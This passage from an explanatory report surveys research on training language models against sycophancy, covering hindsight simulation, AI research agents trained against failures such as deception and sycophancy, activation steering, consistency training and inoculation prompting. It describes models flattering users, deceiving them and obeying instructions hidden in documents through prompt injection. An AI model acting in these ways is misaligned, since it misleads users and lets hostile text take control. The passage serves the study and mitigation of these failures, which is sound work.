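Hindsight works well in a shop because the customer soon learns whether the television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation needn't be accurate to remove the incentive to mislead, as long as the assistant's reply can't influence it. For the Christmas quarrel, though, the simulator would have to use the brother-in-law's account of his sister-in-law to predict her reaction. Waiting for real consequences would avoid that problem but take weeks or months. Some consequences also never become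 clear, as with the Claude users who adopted false beliefs and kept them.

### Training directly against sycophancy

Developers can also measure sycophancy automatically and train against it, without relying on anyone to notice it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, working on each failure separately. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score, then kept trying for up to 48 hours.

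For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues worked on Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. The score for each method combined tests of factual answers and of feedback on people's work with a test based on r/AmITheAsshole. They calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed on each test, then took the geometric mean, so failing to improve on just one test gave a method a score of zero. The best method closed 26.4% of the gap, which would raise a model from 40% on a test to about 56%.

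The 26.4% improvement was the smallest among the ten failures. According to Anthropic, where two of the researchers work, the agents closed up to 96% of the gap on other failures. The 26.4% also probably overstates the true improvement, because it is the best of many noisy scores. However, the best sycophancy method beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen, in which users' questions contain false assumptions.

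The winning method shifted the model's activations away from sycophancy, then trained the model to reproduce the resulting answers. Ordinary training on example answers closed no more than 6.0% of the gap, even when the agents could write unlimited examples. This fits the finding by Vennemeyer and colleagues that sycophantic agreement has its own direction in a model's activations.

The agents cost about $4 an hour to run. For all ten failures, the best method made the model somewhat worse at following instructions. The drop was between 9.5 and 12 points for five of the failures, not including sycophancy. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the check for lost ability could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

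Training against a single test can also fail to improve results on other tests of the same failure. When Chen and colleagues scored agents on only one test of prompt injection (getting a model to obey instructions hidden in a document), the best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of prompt injection, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. This problem seems just as likely with sycophancy, since different tests of it can rank the same model in opposite ways.

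A model can become too quick to disagree, just as a user can become too suspicious. If every test question comes from a mistaken user, a model will score well by contradicting everyone. One of the methods Chen and colleagues describe for dealing with deception guards against this by training the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the user's statement is true, so that it has to correct the false statement and accept the true one.

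Consistency training applies the logic of the paired test by teaching a model to answer a prompt containing the user's opinion as it would if the opinion were left out. Nobody has to supply the correct answer. In a 2025 experiment by Alex Irpan and colleagues, this raised the rate at which a small Gemma model avoided sycophancy from 49% to about 62%, with almost no loss of general knowledge. But because the model learns from its own answers, the training can also reinforce any flaws in them.

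A model trained to agree less may still fail to correct the user. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested a method that trains a model on prompts openly asking for the bad behaviour, in the hope that the model won't do it unasked. (Despite the name, the method is unrelated to inoculation against misinformation.) On arithmetic questions, it rarely led the model to reject the user's false claim and give the right answer.

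Most of this evidence comes from automated tests, often with a language model as judge, and these judges rated the difference between sycophantic and challenging chatbots as larger than people did. These tests don't measure whether people make better decisions with a retrained assistant. The students in *Invisible Saboteurs* did better with the candid chatbot, but it had extra information about their mistakes. A fairer trial would have people use the same assistant either before or after it was trained against sycophancy. It would also include users who are right and check whether they still trust the assistant when it agrees with them.
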